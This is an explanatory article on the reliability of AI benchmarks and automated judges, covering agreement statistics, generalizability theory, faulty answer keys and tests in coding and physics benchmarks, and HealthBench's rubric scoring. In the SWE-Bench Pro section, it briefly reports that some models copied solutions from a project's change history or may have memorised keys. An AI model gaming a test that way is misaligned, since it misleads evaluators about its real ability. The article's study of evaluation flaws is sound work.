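| Repeated runs | Answers vary | Answers and grades vary | Answers and choices vary | Answers vary |

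*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measured these sources in several benchmarks. Three automated judges rated a sample of 141 replies from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, as safe or unsafe. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the estimated average score, and disagreement between judges about particular replies accounted for another 16.7%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with an answer key, differences between items accounted for about 80% of the variance. This contrast is what one would expect from the table, although the two benchmarks also differ in their tasks and three judges are too few for a precise estimate.

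A badly worded prompt can make scores inconsistent even when the benchmark has an answer key. In Messing's analysis of MMLU, four prompt wordings gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%, and wording contributed only 2.7% of the variance. Messing excluded a fifth wording, which left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many of its responses broke off early. Including it and counting those responses as wrong would have raised prompt wording's share of the variance to 70%.

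### Agreement between raters

The simplest measure of consistency between two raters is the share of items on which they give the same label. This raw agreement can be high for a trivial reason. Two raters who each call 95% of replies safe will agree about 90% of the time even if neither of them reads the replies. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random in the same proportions they actually used. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement below chance.

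The table shows two invented evaluations in which two raters each label 100 replies.

| | Mixed replies | Mostly safe replies |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters say "safe" | 45 | 90 |
| Only the first rater says "unsafe" | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second rater says "unsafe" | 5 | 5 |
| Both raters say "unsafe" | 45 | 0 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 90.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | −0.05 |
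| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.80 | −0.05 |

In the right-hand column, each rater says "safe" 95 times, so chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. Kappa is then (0.900 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05. The raters agree as often as in the left-hand column, but chance alone would produce about that much agreement.

Krippendorff's alpha makes the comparison in terms of disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

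D_o is the observed disagreement, and D_e is the disagreement you would expect from pooling all the labels and pairing them at random. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability* describes alpha as the default for messy data because it works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. Alpha can also treat a 1 and a 2 on a five-point scale as a smaller disagreement than a 1 and a 5. Weighted kappa does the same for two raters.

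High raw agreement with low kappa is a common pattern known as the kappa paradox. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports that ratings of legal summaries' form matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point, yet kappa was −0.11 because almost all the ratings fell into one category. Safety evaluations often have the same problem, so *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside kappa and alpha.

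*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves kappa out for this reason and instead uses PABAK and Gwet's AC1, in which a dominant label doesn't raise the estimate of chance agreement. For the mostly safe replies above, PABAK is 0.80 and AC1 is 0.89. Those figures are too reassuring if the purpose is to find unsafe replies, since the two raters never agreed that a reply was unsafe. The low kappa is a useful warning here, but it can't show whether the raters are bad at recognising unsafe replies or saw too few of them. Publishing the four counts and adding more unsafe replies to the sample would help more than using a different coefficient.

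A gap between raw agreement and kappa can also come from something other than chance agreement. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared 21 automated judges with human labels on MT-Bench, where people chose the first answer, the second answer, or a tie. The judge with the highest kappa had 84.9% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute such gaps to chance agreement of about one third, but that level of chance agreement would give this judge a kappa of 0.77. Their raw agreement excludes comparisons that people labelled as ties, which probably explains most of the gap.

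### Generalizability theory

Kappa and alpha deal with one source of inconsistency at a time. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, divides the variance in scores among several sources at once and then predicts how consistent a different design would be. Suppose that several raters each score every AI model's answer to every item. Four components determine how consistently the evaluation ranks the models:

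- σ²p, the real differences between models' average performance (p stands for "person", because the theory began with tests of people)
- σ²pi, models' particular strengths and weaknesses on individual items
- σ²pr, raters' leanings towards particular models, such as a liking for one model's style
- σ²pir, everything else, including disagreements over single answers and variation between runs

Some items are hard for every model, and some raters score every model harshly. These effects have their own variance components, but they shift all the models' scores together and don't change the ranking. They matter when the score itself is important, for example when a model must reach 80% to pass.

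With n_i items and n_r raters, the generalizability coefficient is

G = σ²p / (σ²p + σ²pi/n_i + σ²pr/n_r + σ²pir/(n_i·n_r))

Consistency is the share of the variance in models' average scores that reflects real differences between the models. As an invented example, suppose the four components are 0.10, 0.40, 0.05 and 0.45.

| Items | Raters | Ratings per model | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.60 |
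| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.63 |
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 0.73 |
| 25 | 4 | 100 | 0.75 |
| 50 | 3 | 150 | 0.78 |

Doubling the number of items barely helps. With a single rater, even an unlimited number of items would raise the coefficient only to 0.67, because adding items doesn't reduce the rater's leanings. The leanings are the smallest component, at 0.05, but with 50 items they are larger than the 0.40 component, which falls to 0.008. An answer key would remove the leanings. The coefficient for 50 items would then be between 0.85 and 0.93, depending on how much of the 0.45 component comes from raters and how much from the models' own variation between runs.

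Instead of having three raters score everything, the evaluator can give each of the 50 items to a different rater, who scores all the models' answers to it. Each rater's leanings then affect only one item, and the coefficient rises to 0.85 with no more ratings than in the first row. The drawback is that the evaluator must recruit 50 qualified raters.

This distinction helps explain conflicting advice about rating budgets. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rankings were more stable when raters scored a set of documents once than when they scored half as many documents twice. The formula supports the same choice if every item has its own raters, because using more items for a fixed number of ratings reduces the σ²pi term.

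Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, studied comparisons of which of two AI systems comes closer to human ratings, with those ratings serving as the reference. They ran simulations based on five real datasets, on subjects such as toxicity and chatbot safety. According to the technology news site The Decoder, they found that the usual one to five raters per item were often too few for reproducible comparisons. A follow-up, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), accounted for the same people rating many items. On a toxicity dataset, the best number of raters per item rose from 9 to 20.

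### Repeated runs and error bars

Evaluators who use an automated judge often run it several times and report how well it agrees with itself. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) shows that this can be misleading. Kishore simulated scores for 120 requests written by learners of English, with three automated judges, four prompt wordings and five runs of each combination. For a single judge with a single prompt, Krippendorff's alpha across runs was typically 0.93, but the generalizability coefficient was only 0.74 when other judges and prompts counted as equally acceptable choices.

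Running the same combination five times raised the coefficient to 0.78. Running each of two prompts once with each of two judges gave 0.88 and needed only four calls per request. Kishore chose the variances, so these numbers illustrate the calculation and aren't evidence about real judges.

Messing's real data show the same pattern. On the AILuminate sample, using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Increasing this to five prompts, three judges and eight repeats reduced it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

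Repeats help more when an evaluator compares two models on the same items. The items' general difficulty then cancels out, which removes much of the variance that adding items would otherwise reduce. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that in such paired comparisons, the noise from generating new answers usually exceeds the noise from sampling items. Averaging several answers per item can therefore make a difference between the models much easier to detect.

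An error bar based only on repeated runs is too narrow for most claims. The Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard, which tests AI agents on command-line tasks, bases its intervals on reruns of the same 89 tasks. These intervals do not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other. When Messing added the variation between tasks and between harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions), the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

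Collecting more data can make this problem worse. Messing used votes from Chatbot Arena to calculate ordinary 95% intervals from one judge and one prompt, then checked how often they contained the average over all the judges and prompts. With 2,000 comparisons, the intervals contained that average only 78% of the time, because the extra comparisons had narrowed them around the one judge's average.

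Whether a source of variation counts as error depends on the claim. If Kishore's three judges are the official instrument and nobody wants to generalise to other judges, their differences stop counting as error, and the coefficient for four prompts and three judges rises from 0.93 to 0.98. The same applies to items. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes accuracy on a particular benchmark from accuracy on the wider set of possible items, which needs a wider error bar.

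### How an unreliable reference limits correlations

Evaluators often validate an automated judge by correlating its scores with human ratings. Random error in either set of scores pulls the correlation towards zero, an effect called attenuation:

r_observed = r_true × √(ρ_x × ρ_y)

Here ρ_x and ρ_y are the reliabilities of the two sets of scores. A judge's expected correlation with the reference is at most √ρ_y, even if the judge is perfect, with ρ_x and r_true both equal to 1. If the human ratings have a reliability of 0.49, this limit is 0.70.

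This ceiling can be very low. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compared automated judges with workers who rated AI responses to tasks from their own occupations. The average ratings for whole occupations had a reliability of only about 0.093, which limits any correlation with them to about 0.30. A judge that correlates at 0.25 with those averages may therefore be excellent.

More raters per item raise the ceiling. If one rating has reliability ρ, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the average of k ratings a reliability of kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ). In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), people rated how safe places looked in images. The ceiling rose from 0.366 with one rating per image to 0.780 with ten and 0.870 with twenty.

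The study averaged 7.4 ratings per image, which put a ceiling of 0.737 on the correlation a system could be expected to reach with those ratings. Its AI system reached 0.262. Dividing 0.262 by 0.737 gives 0.355, an estimate of the system's correlation with perfectly reliable ratings. Noise in the ratings therefore explains only a small part of the system's weak result.

Correlations corrected for unreliability should be interpreted with care, because underestimating reliability inflates them. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a rule for reducing corrected values that exceed 1, the maximum for a correlation.

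The ceiling also differs from human performance. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) used the consensus of 80 raters as its reference for fluency in a second language. The consensus was reliable enough that a perfect scorer could correlate with it at 0.99, but a single trained rater reached only 0.62. An automated judge that correlates at 0.65 with such a reference is better than a typical rater but still far from perfect.

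### Why reliability misses a constant bias

Adding the same amount to every score changes the average but none of the differences between scores. Variances and correlations stay the same, as does every coefficient calculated from them, so a bathroom scale that reads 2 kg too high can still be perfectly reliable.

Lyu and Thompson's judges had errors of this kind. The workers considered 61.1% of the AI responses good enough to use without edits. The judges' estimates of this share ranged from 3.0% to 97.9% across 33 combinations of judge and settings, although all 33 ranked the responses better than chance. Noise in the workers' ratings can't explain these gaps, because random errors lower correlations but don't shift an average in one direction.

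A bias that favours some answers over others can even raise the generalizability coefficient. Kishore made all the simulated judges favour longer texts. Because the judges shared this bias, the calculation treated the extra points for length as real differences in quality. The combined scores had a coefficient of 0.93 and correlated at 0.88 with the human average. The bias appeared only when Kishore checked whether the gap between automated and human scores grew with length, and found that it rose by 0.23 points on the five-point range for every 9.5 extra words.

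An evaluator can detect a bias through inconsistency only by varying whatever causes the bias. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B, a small language model from Alibaba, had a test–retest reliability of 0.992 as a judge. But when they showed it every pair of answers in both orders, it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time. Repeating the same order would not have revealed this bias. Swapping the order makes a biased judge's verdicts inconsistent, and averaging over the two orders cancels much of the bias.

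### Why physicians disagree in HealthBench

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, divided up the variance in physicians' ratings from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, in which graders check replies against written criteria. The data contain 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether a reply met a criterion. Most cases, each consisting of one criterion applied to one reply, had two physicians, and physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

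Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variance in the judgements, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. The other 81.8% was at the level of the individual case. Because the statistical model had no separate term for the case, this 81.8% includes real differences in quality, where one reply clearly met its criterion and another clearly didn't, as well as disagreement over difficult cases.

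Other figures in the paper allow a rough split of the 81.8 percentage points. For yes-or-no judgements, the variance within cases is half the rate at which pairs of physicians disagree. That rate is about 22%, so the variance within cases is about 0.11, or 61% of the total variance of 0.18. Subtracting the 2.4% for physicians' general leniency leaves about 59 points of disagreement over particular cases. The remaining 23 or so points are differences between cases that physicians would tend to agree on.

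Borgohain and Mariathas also looked for predictors of disagreement. The criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Removing the votes of seven physicians with unusual grading patterns lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. No two medical specialties differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons.

The kind of uncertainty in the conversation mattered more. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled some conversations as having either reducible uncertainty or only irreducible uncertainty. Reducible uncertainty comes from missing context or ambiguous phrasing, such as when a parent asks about a fever without giving the child's age. Uncertainty is irreducible when the medical question has no clear answer.

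| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Any reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Reducible uncertainty more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while irreducible uncertainty made no detectable difference. The second result is surprising, but physicians may be able to agree that a reply handles an open question well even when none of them could answer the question.

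These results suggest that rewriting the criteria would do little if the new ones resembled the old. But the data cover only 34 criteria, so a very different style of criterion might still work better.

Supplying missing details looks more promising. Borgohain and Mariathas call the effect modest because the uncertainty labels explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, but the practical gain could be larger than that sounds. If disagreement in the third row fell to the level of the first, the overall rate for these cases would fall from about 19% to 13%, nearly a third fewer disagreements. This assumes that the missing information causes the disagreement, but conversations with gaps may also attract criteria that are harder to judge. Evaluators will also want to keep some gaps, since real patients leave things out and a good reply may need to ask about them.

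Adding physicians would make the score for each case more stable. On the rough split above, one physician's judgement of a case has a reliability of about 0.39, the average of two about 0.56, and the average of five about 0.76. If physicians disagree because each one's answers vary from day to day, averaging reduces that noise. If they hold stable but opposing views, even twenty physicians would measure the disagreement more precisely without resolving it. No physician in the data judged the same case twice, so the amount of each kind of disagreement is still unknown. Asking some of them to regrade old cases would be an inexpensive way to find out before paying for more raters.

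## Answer keys and automated tests as the reference

Graders who use an answer key can't disagree as the HealthBench physicians did, but repeating the evaluation won't reveal a mistake in the key. The same is true of the automated tests that check a model's code.

### How an output becomes a score

A program scores the multiple-choice version of the fever question by searching the model's reply for the option it chose and comparing that option with the key. It awards 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, then averages the scores over all the questions.

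Scoring software can mark a correct answer wrong because it fails to find the answer in the model's reply. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, found this fault in their own software when they tested Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, on questions about common misconceptions. The program recognised an answer in only 44% of the replies and counted the rest as wrong. A looser program may instead give credit for an answer that the model never clearly stated. *The Metanym Game* (2026) rescored twelve models on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond and counted only replies with an explicit final answer. Three models lost between 1.5 and 3.5 points.

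Matching is harder when the answer is a formula or a phrase. One question in PHYBench, a physics benchmark, asks for the tension in a rope. GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, answered P/(3√6), and the key was √6P/18. These are equal, but the scoring program, which compares how expressions are written, gave the answer zero. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review 56 PHYBench questions on which the program had rejected all of GPT-5.6-Sol's attempts. The answer was correct in 40 cases, the question or key was faulty in 13, and the model had made a mistake in only 3.

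Scores also depend on the answer format. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave 14 models medical exam questions with and without the answer options. A language model judged whether each free-text answer matched the key. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% with the options to 50.9% without them. Part of that drop may come from the judge, or from questions that are hard to interpret without their options. Even so, 82.3% clearly doesn't measure how often these models would produce the right answer without seeing the options.

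Coding benchmarks use tests instead of an answer key. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how this works in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. The model receives a bug report and the code from before developers fixed the bug, then writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. Others already pass and should still pass afterward, to check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The patch must pass all of these tests, and the model can't see any of them.

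People make several decisions before this mechanical grading begins.

| Decision | Fever question | Coding task |
|---|---|---|
| What to ask | The writer chooses which details of the baby's condition to give | The benchmark's builders choose a bug report and decide what to include in the prompt |
| What counts as correct | A doctor selects "have the baby seen now" | The project's developers write tests to check their own fix |
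| How to run the grading | A programmer decides which ways of stating an option to recognise | A programmer chooses the operating system and software versions for the tests |
| Which items to keep | Reviewers remove questions they find ambiguous | Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks to select the 500 in SWE-bench Verified |

### Four faults in keys and tests

An answer key can be wrong. One question in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 difficult questions written by experts, asks for the value of (1 − cos θ₁₄) / (1 − cos θ₃₄), where each θ is the angle between two stars. The key gave −√2, but the ratio can't be negative because a cosine is never greater than 1. The correct answer is 2 − √2. According to a reviewer in the study by Ansari and colleagues, the person who wrote the key had the correct formula but made a mistake in the final arithmetic.

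Tests can be wrong in the same way. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a task from SWE-Bench Pro, a newer coding benchmark. Developers of a program called Flipt had mistakenly made the operator "is not one of" do the same thing as "is one of". They later fixed it, but the benchmark uses the tests from the faulty version. One test checks whether 3 "is not one of" 5, 3.14159 and 4. A correct program returns "true" and fails because the test expects "false".

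**Tests can require more than the prompt states.** In one SWE-bench Verified task, the model has to make a diagram tool read the type hints in Python code. The hidden tests import a function named `get_annotation`, a name the original developer chose and the prompt never mentions, so a correct patch that gives the function another name will fail.

**The prompt omits requirements.** Another task comes from a change that fixed three problems in a mathematical function. The prompt describes only one of them but the tests cover all three, so models often fixed the described problem and still failed. Adding the other two problems to the prompt would fix this task, whereas the `get_annotation` task needs a looser test. Exam questions can also omit requirements. A question in the physics benchmark CritPt asked for an energy without specifying which of two common conventions to use, and the resulting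 answers differ by a factor of four.

**The test checks too little.** This fault raises scores, while the others usually lower them. One SWE-Bench Pro task is to let people register on a forum with an invitation but no email address. Both relevant tests supply an email address, so a patch could pass without adding the feature.

### The arithmetic of wrong keys

Suppose a model answers a share *a* of questions correctly, a share *e* of the keys are wrong, and the model's answer matches a wrong key with probability *m*. If wrong keys are no more common on hard questions than on easy ones, the expected score is

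observed score = a(1 − e) + e × m

If 10% of the answer keys are wrong and no wrong model answer happens to match a wrong key, a model with a true accuracy of 95% scores 85.5%, and one with a true accuracy of 90% scores 81%. The gap between them shrinks from 5 points to 4.5. A perfect model would score 90%, so both models look further from perfect than they are.

If an audit finds that 100 of a benchmark's 1,000 answer keys are wrong, a model can score above 90% only by matching some of those keys. A score of 94% requires at least 40 such matches, too many for random errors to plausibly explain. The model may have memorised the keys, or it may share a misconception with the people who wrote them. The auditors may also have been mistaken, and some of the "wrong" keys may be right.

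OpenAI found a similar warning sign when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI staff had considered almost impossible. The tests for one task required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the prompt didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included a statement that the software had probably gained this parameter around version 4.1, so the model had apparently learned about the real fix during training.

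Having seen a benchmark doesn't always inflate a model's score, though. The strongest models that Nananukul and Kejriwal tested could reconstruct about a quarter of the medical questions from the answer options alone, which suggests that the models had seen those questions before. But their accuracy held up on the questions they couldn't reconstruct.

Wrong keys don't change the ranking of the models if *m*, the share of wrong keys a model matches, is zero for all of them. They can reverse it if some models match wrong keys more often than others. For example, suppose 10% of the keys are wrong. A model that gets 90% of the correctly keyed questions right and matches none of the wrong keys would score 81%. A model that gets 88% of the correctly keyed questions right and matches half of the wrong keys would score 84.2%.

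### Audits of question-and-answer benchmarks

This kind of reversal seems to have happened in word sense disambiguation, the task of deciding which dictionary meaning a word has in a sentence. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) scored the same predictions against the original key and two successive corrections of it. For the second correction, three lexicographers reviewed 363 suspicious items, which led to 211 changed labels and 56 removed items.

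| System | Original key | First correction | Second correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANDWiCH | 86.6% | 86.1% | 85.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6% | 91.9% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 91.8% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2% | 92.1% | 94.9% |

SANDWiCH, a specialised system, led on the original key but is about ten points behind on the latest one. Because its predictions never changed, the reversal must come entirely from the change of key. Specialised systems learn from human-labelled examples, so they may also learn the labellers' mistakes. Three older specialised systems improved by several points when Philippov and colleagues retrained them on corrected examples, which supports this explanation.

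A panel built around GPT-5.5 chose which items the lexicographers would review, which could have favoured that model. But the second correction raised the score of Claude Fable 5, which came out after the panel had finished, by almost as much (3.3 points, compared with 3.8 for GPT-5.5).

Rankings of general-purpose models have been more stable. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 items of Humanity's Last Exam. They confirmed 668, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Scores rose by 7 to 10 points on average, and the seven models in their results table kept the same order. But on just the items with a revised question or answer, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first.

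The physics audit by Ansari and colleagues produced much larger changes. On the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the team removed 86 of the 202 questions. On CritPt it rose from 32.3% to 87.5%, but faulty questions explain only a small part of that rise, because the model already scored 82.6% under the team's own grading procedure before they repaired any questions. The team had no access to CritPt's official answers, so their physicists worked out new ones.

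GPT-5.6-Sol also rose from last to first among three leading models on PHYBench. This result needs caution because, on four of the six benchmarks, the reviewers saw only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed. They removed faulty questions it had been marked wrong on, but not those where its answer had matched a wrong key. On CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, where experts reviewed questions regardless of how the model had answered, the three models kept their order. The only change was that Kimi K3, an open model, lost a half-point lead on CMT-Benchmark and dropped to third.

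Deciding whether a key is wrong also takes judgement. Two physicists independently classified 196 of the rejected answers as a model error, a grading error or a faulty question, and they disagreed on 56. Most of these disagreements were about whether the question or the grading was wrong. In 22 cases, or 11% of the 196, they disagreed about whether the model had made an error.

Small leads are the most vulnerable to faulty benchmark items. *SALUS* (2026) examined BIRD, a benchmark in which systems turn questions into database queries, and estimated how much its faulty items could shift the scores. On the 1,534 development questions, it could not separate the top system from any of the next 20 with 95% confidence.

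An automated audit suggests faults are common across the field. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to inspect 34,285 tasks with checkable answers from 168 benchmarks. The model flagged major faults in 25.7% of the tasks, with rates ranging from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety and alignment. Human reviewers fully confirmed 73% of the 56 major findings they checked. If that rate held for all the major findings, the share of tasks with major faults would be closer to a fifth, not counting faults the model missed.

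### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified results in February 2026, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Scale AI's benchmark has 731 public tasks in four programming languages, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. OpenAI then audited the benchmark and retracted its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which Verdent's *What is SWE-Bench Pro* dates to July 8, 2026.

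An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks as potentially broken. AI agents then investigated each one by running tests and studying how models had failed, and a researcher made the final decision. This process labelled 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken overall.

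Both reviews covered only the 286 flagged tasks, so any broken tasks among the other 445 would raise the total. Tests that check too little seem the most likely to have been missed, because the filter relied partly on models' failures and lenient tests cause few failures. Engineers chose low coverage as the main problem for only 9.4% of the benchmark. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* instead audited 100 tasks chosen at random and found lenient tests to be among the most common problems, although it relied partly on Claude's analysis.

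OpenAI also notes that the best pass rate on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A pass rate of 80.3% would be impossible if 30% of the tasks were broken and no patch could pass a broken task, because the highest possible score would then be 70%.

A pass rate of 80.3% means the model passed about 587 tasks. The engineers counted only 482 sound tasks, so even if the model passed all of those, it must also have passed at least 105 of the 249 broken ones. If the agents' count of 200 broken tasks is used instead, the minimum is 56.

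Lenient tests explain some of these passes, but the engineers' 9.4% amounts to about 69 tasks, fewer than 105. The remaining passes must come from tasks with other faults. A model can pass an overly strict test by guessing or remembering the function name that the original developer chose. It can also look up the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro in mid-June because some models copied solutions from a project's change history.

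The true success rate is therefore very uncertain. By the engineers' count, a model with 587 passes could have solved anywhere from 338 (70%) to all 482 of the sound tasks. The lower figure assumes that it passed every broken task. Both extremes are unlikely, but we can't tell from the headline score where the model falls between them.

### Would maintainers accept the code?

Even a sound test covers only part of what makes code useful. In March 2026 METR published a study that compared SWE-bench Verified's tests with the judgement of maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project. Four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 patches by AI models. METR didn't tell them whether a person or an AI system had written each patch. The maintainers decided whether to merge each patch into the project or request changes. In its main analysis, METR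 counted any patch that failed the tests as one the maintainers would have rejected.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by human developers that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR treated that figure as the best score anyone could expect and divided the models' acceptance rates by it, so a model with a raw rate of 34% would get an adjusted rate of 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the test pass rate.

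Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These two gaps imply that about 57.6% of the AI patches passed the tests and the maintainers accepted about 22.7%, or 33.4% after adjustment. The adjustment rests on 47 patches, so sampling error alone could put the true acceptance rate for human patches anywhere from about 55% to 81%, and the adjusted gap anywhere from roughly 16 to 30 points. The gap is therefore real, but METR's standard error of 2.7 points understates the uncertainty about its size.

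Some of the maintainers' objections concerned code quality, such as wordy code or a failure to follow the project's conventions, which the tests weren't designed to check. In other cases the maintainers found that a patch broke other code or didn't fix the original problem, which means the tests had checked too little.

The maintainers' judgement is also an imperfect reference, since they would have approved only 68% of the human patches that their projects had already accepted. Standards may have changed since then, and maintainers may differ in taste. The disagreement was often about finishing touches, since they rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. When METR used that 80% mark as the pass criterion for the AI patches too, the models' scores were still only about half their test scores.

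METR found little sign that the tests rejected good patches. The maintainers also reviewed patches that had failed the tests on 27 tasks, and found a valid patch for only one task. In OpenAI's February audit, by contrast, at least 59.4% of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks had tests that rejected working solutions or had other serious flaws. These findings may not conflict, because OpenAI deliberately chose tasks that its o3 model often failed, where faulty tests are most likely. Also, a test that would reject some correct solutions may still accept the one a model writes. METR's 27 tasks weren't a random sample either, so the true rate of wrongly rejected patches remains unclear.

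METR lists several limits to its study. It covers 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and 3 of its 12 projects, and the newest model included is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The maintainers couldn't run the automated checks they normally use, and they may have recognised some of the human patches. METR also found that maintainer acceptance was rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but it considers this weak evidence because the result depends on which models are included.

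The models also had only one attempt at each task, whereas a human developer normally revises a patch after a maintainer comments on it. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable code, and thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems.

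## Rubrics: judging against written criteria

The maintainers in METR's study objected to some things, such as wordy code, that are hard to test automatically but easy to write down as criteria. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, survey the use of rubrics with language models. They argue that an effective rubric consists of separate criteria that graders can check independently.

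A rubric lies between an answer key and an opinion. Somebody fixes the standard in advance, as with a key, so graders can't give points for whatever they like. But graders still have to use judgement, for example to decide whether a chatbot that tells the parent of a feverish baby to "get medical advice soon" has met the criterion "tells the parent to have the baby seen straight away". Whoever writes the rubric also makes a value judgement in choosing the criteria and how many points each is worth.

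Rubrics also differ in how finely they divide quality. Chen and colleagues distinguish holistic rubrics, which produce one overall judgement, from analytic rubrics, which score dimensions such as accuracy and clarity separately. Atomic rubrics divide quality further, into statements that are either true or false of a reply.

### How HealthBench scores a reply

HealthBench, which Rahul Arora and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2025, uses an atomic rubric. It contains 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 different criteria, and 262 physicians took part in the project. Most criteria apply to a single conversation, but 34 "consensus" criteria recur in many of them. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench's rubrics to grade Google's AI Overviews. About 85% of the 41,180 criteria in that study were specific to one conversation, and about 30% described content an answer should avoid.

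Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. The scoring has three steps:

1. GPT-4.1 reads the conversation, the reply and one criterion, and decides whether the reply meets it. It doesn't see how many points the criterion is worth.
2. A program adds up the points of all the criteria that the reply meets, including negative points for harmful content or serious omissions.
3. The program divides the total by the sum of the positive points available.

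*OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a clinician asks about a patient with haemophilia whose blood pressure is falling after a joint bleed. A reply earns 10 points for telling the clinician in its first two sentences to call for emergency help, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for giving the dose of clotting factor. It loses 10 if it never directs the clinician to emergency help. The example reply mentioned fluids but gave neither the dose nor the emergency instruction, so its total was 7 − 10 = −3 out of a possible 25. Under the rule the paper describes, a negative result counts as 0.

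Omitting the emergency instruction lowers the score by more than the 10 points assigned to it. A reply that does everything else but gives the instruction too late scores 15 out of 25, or 60%. If it leaves the instruction out, it also incurs the penalty and scores 20%. That is a sensible way to treat an omission that could kill the patient, but a reader has to look at both criteria together to see the full effect.

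OpenAI checked the grader by using macro-F1 to compare its decisions with physicians' judgements on the consensus criteria. The F1 score for "met" combines the share of the grader's "met" decisions that physicians agreed with and the share of physicians' "met" decisions that the grader also made. Macro-F1 is the average of this score and the corresponding score for "not met". Physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so a grader that always answered "met" would agree with them 77% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only about 0.44.

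Borgohain and Mariathas report that GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 for agreement with physicians. *MeditronFO* (2026) compared individual physicians with their colleagues in the same way, and the physicians scored 0.672. GPT-4.1 therefore agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with one another.

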